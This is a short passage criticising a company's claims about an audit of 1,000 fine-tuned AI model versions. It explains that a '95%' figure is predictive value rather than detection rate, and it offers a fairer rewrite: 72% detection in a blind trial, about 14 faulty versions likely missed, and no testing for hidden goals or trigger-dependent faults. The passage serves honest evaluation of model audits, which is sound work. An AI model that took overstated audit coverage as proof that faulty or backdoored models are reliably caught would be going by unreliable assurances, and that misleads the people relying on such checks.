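The 95% is the predictive value, 36 correct flags out of 38, but most readers would take it for a detection rate. "Every known faulty model" is true of the first 36 only because the company didn't know about the faults its audit had missed, and the check of cleared versions has since found two. A fair version would be longer:

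> Our audit flagged 38 of 1,000 fine-tuned versions, and we confirmed that 36 of them give harmful answers. In a blind trial, the same procedure found 43 of 60 versions with planted faults of this kind (72%, 95% interval 59% to 83%) and flagged none of 180 sound versions. At that rate, the live audit missed about 14 faulty versions. We found two of these by checking a random sample of the versions that passed. We did not test for hidden goals or for faults that need a trigger.
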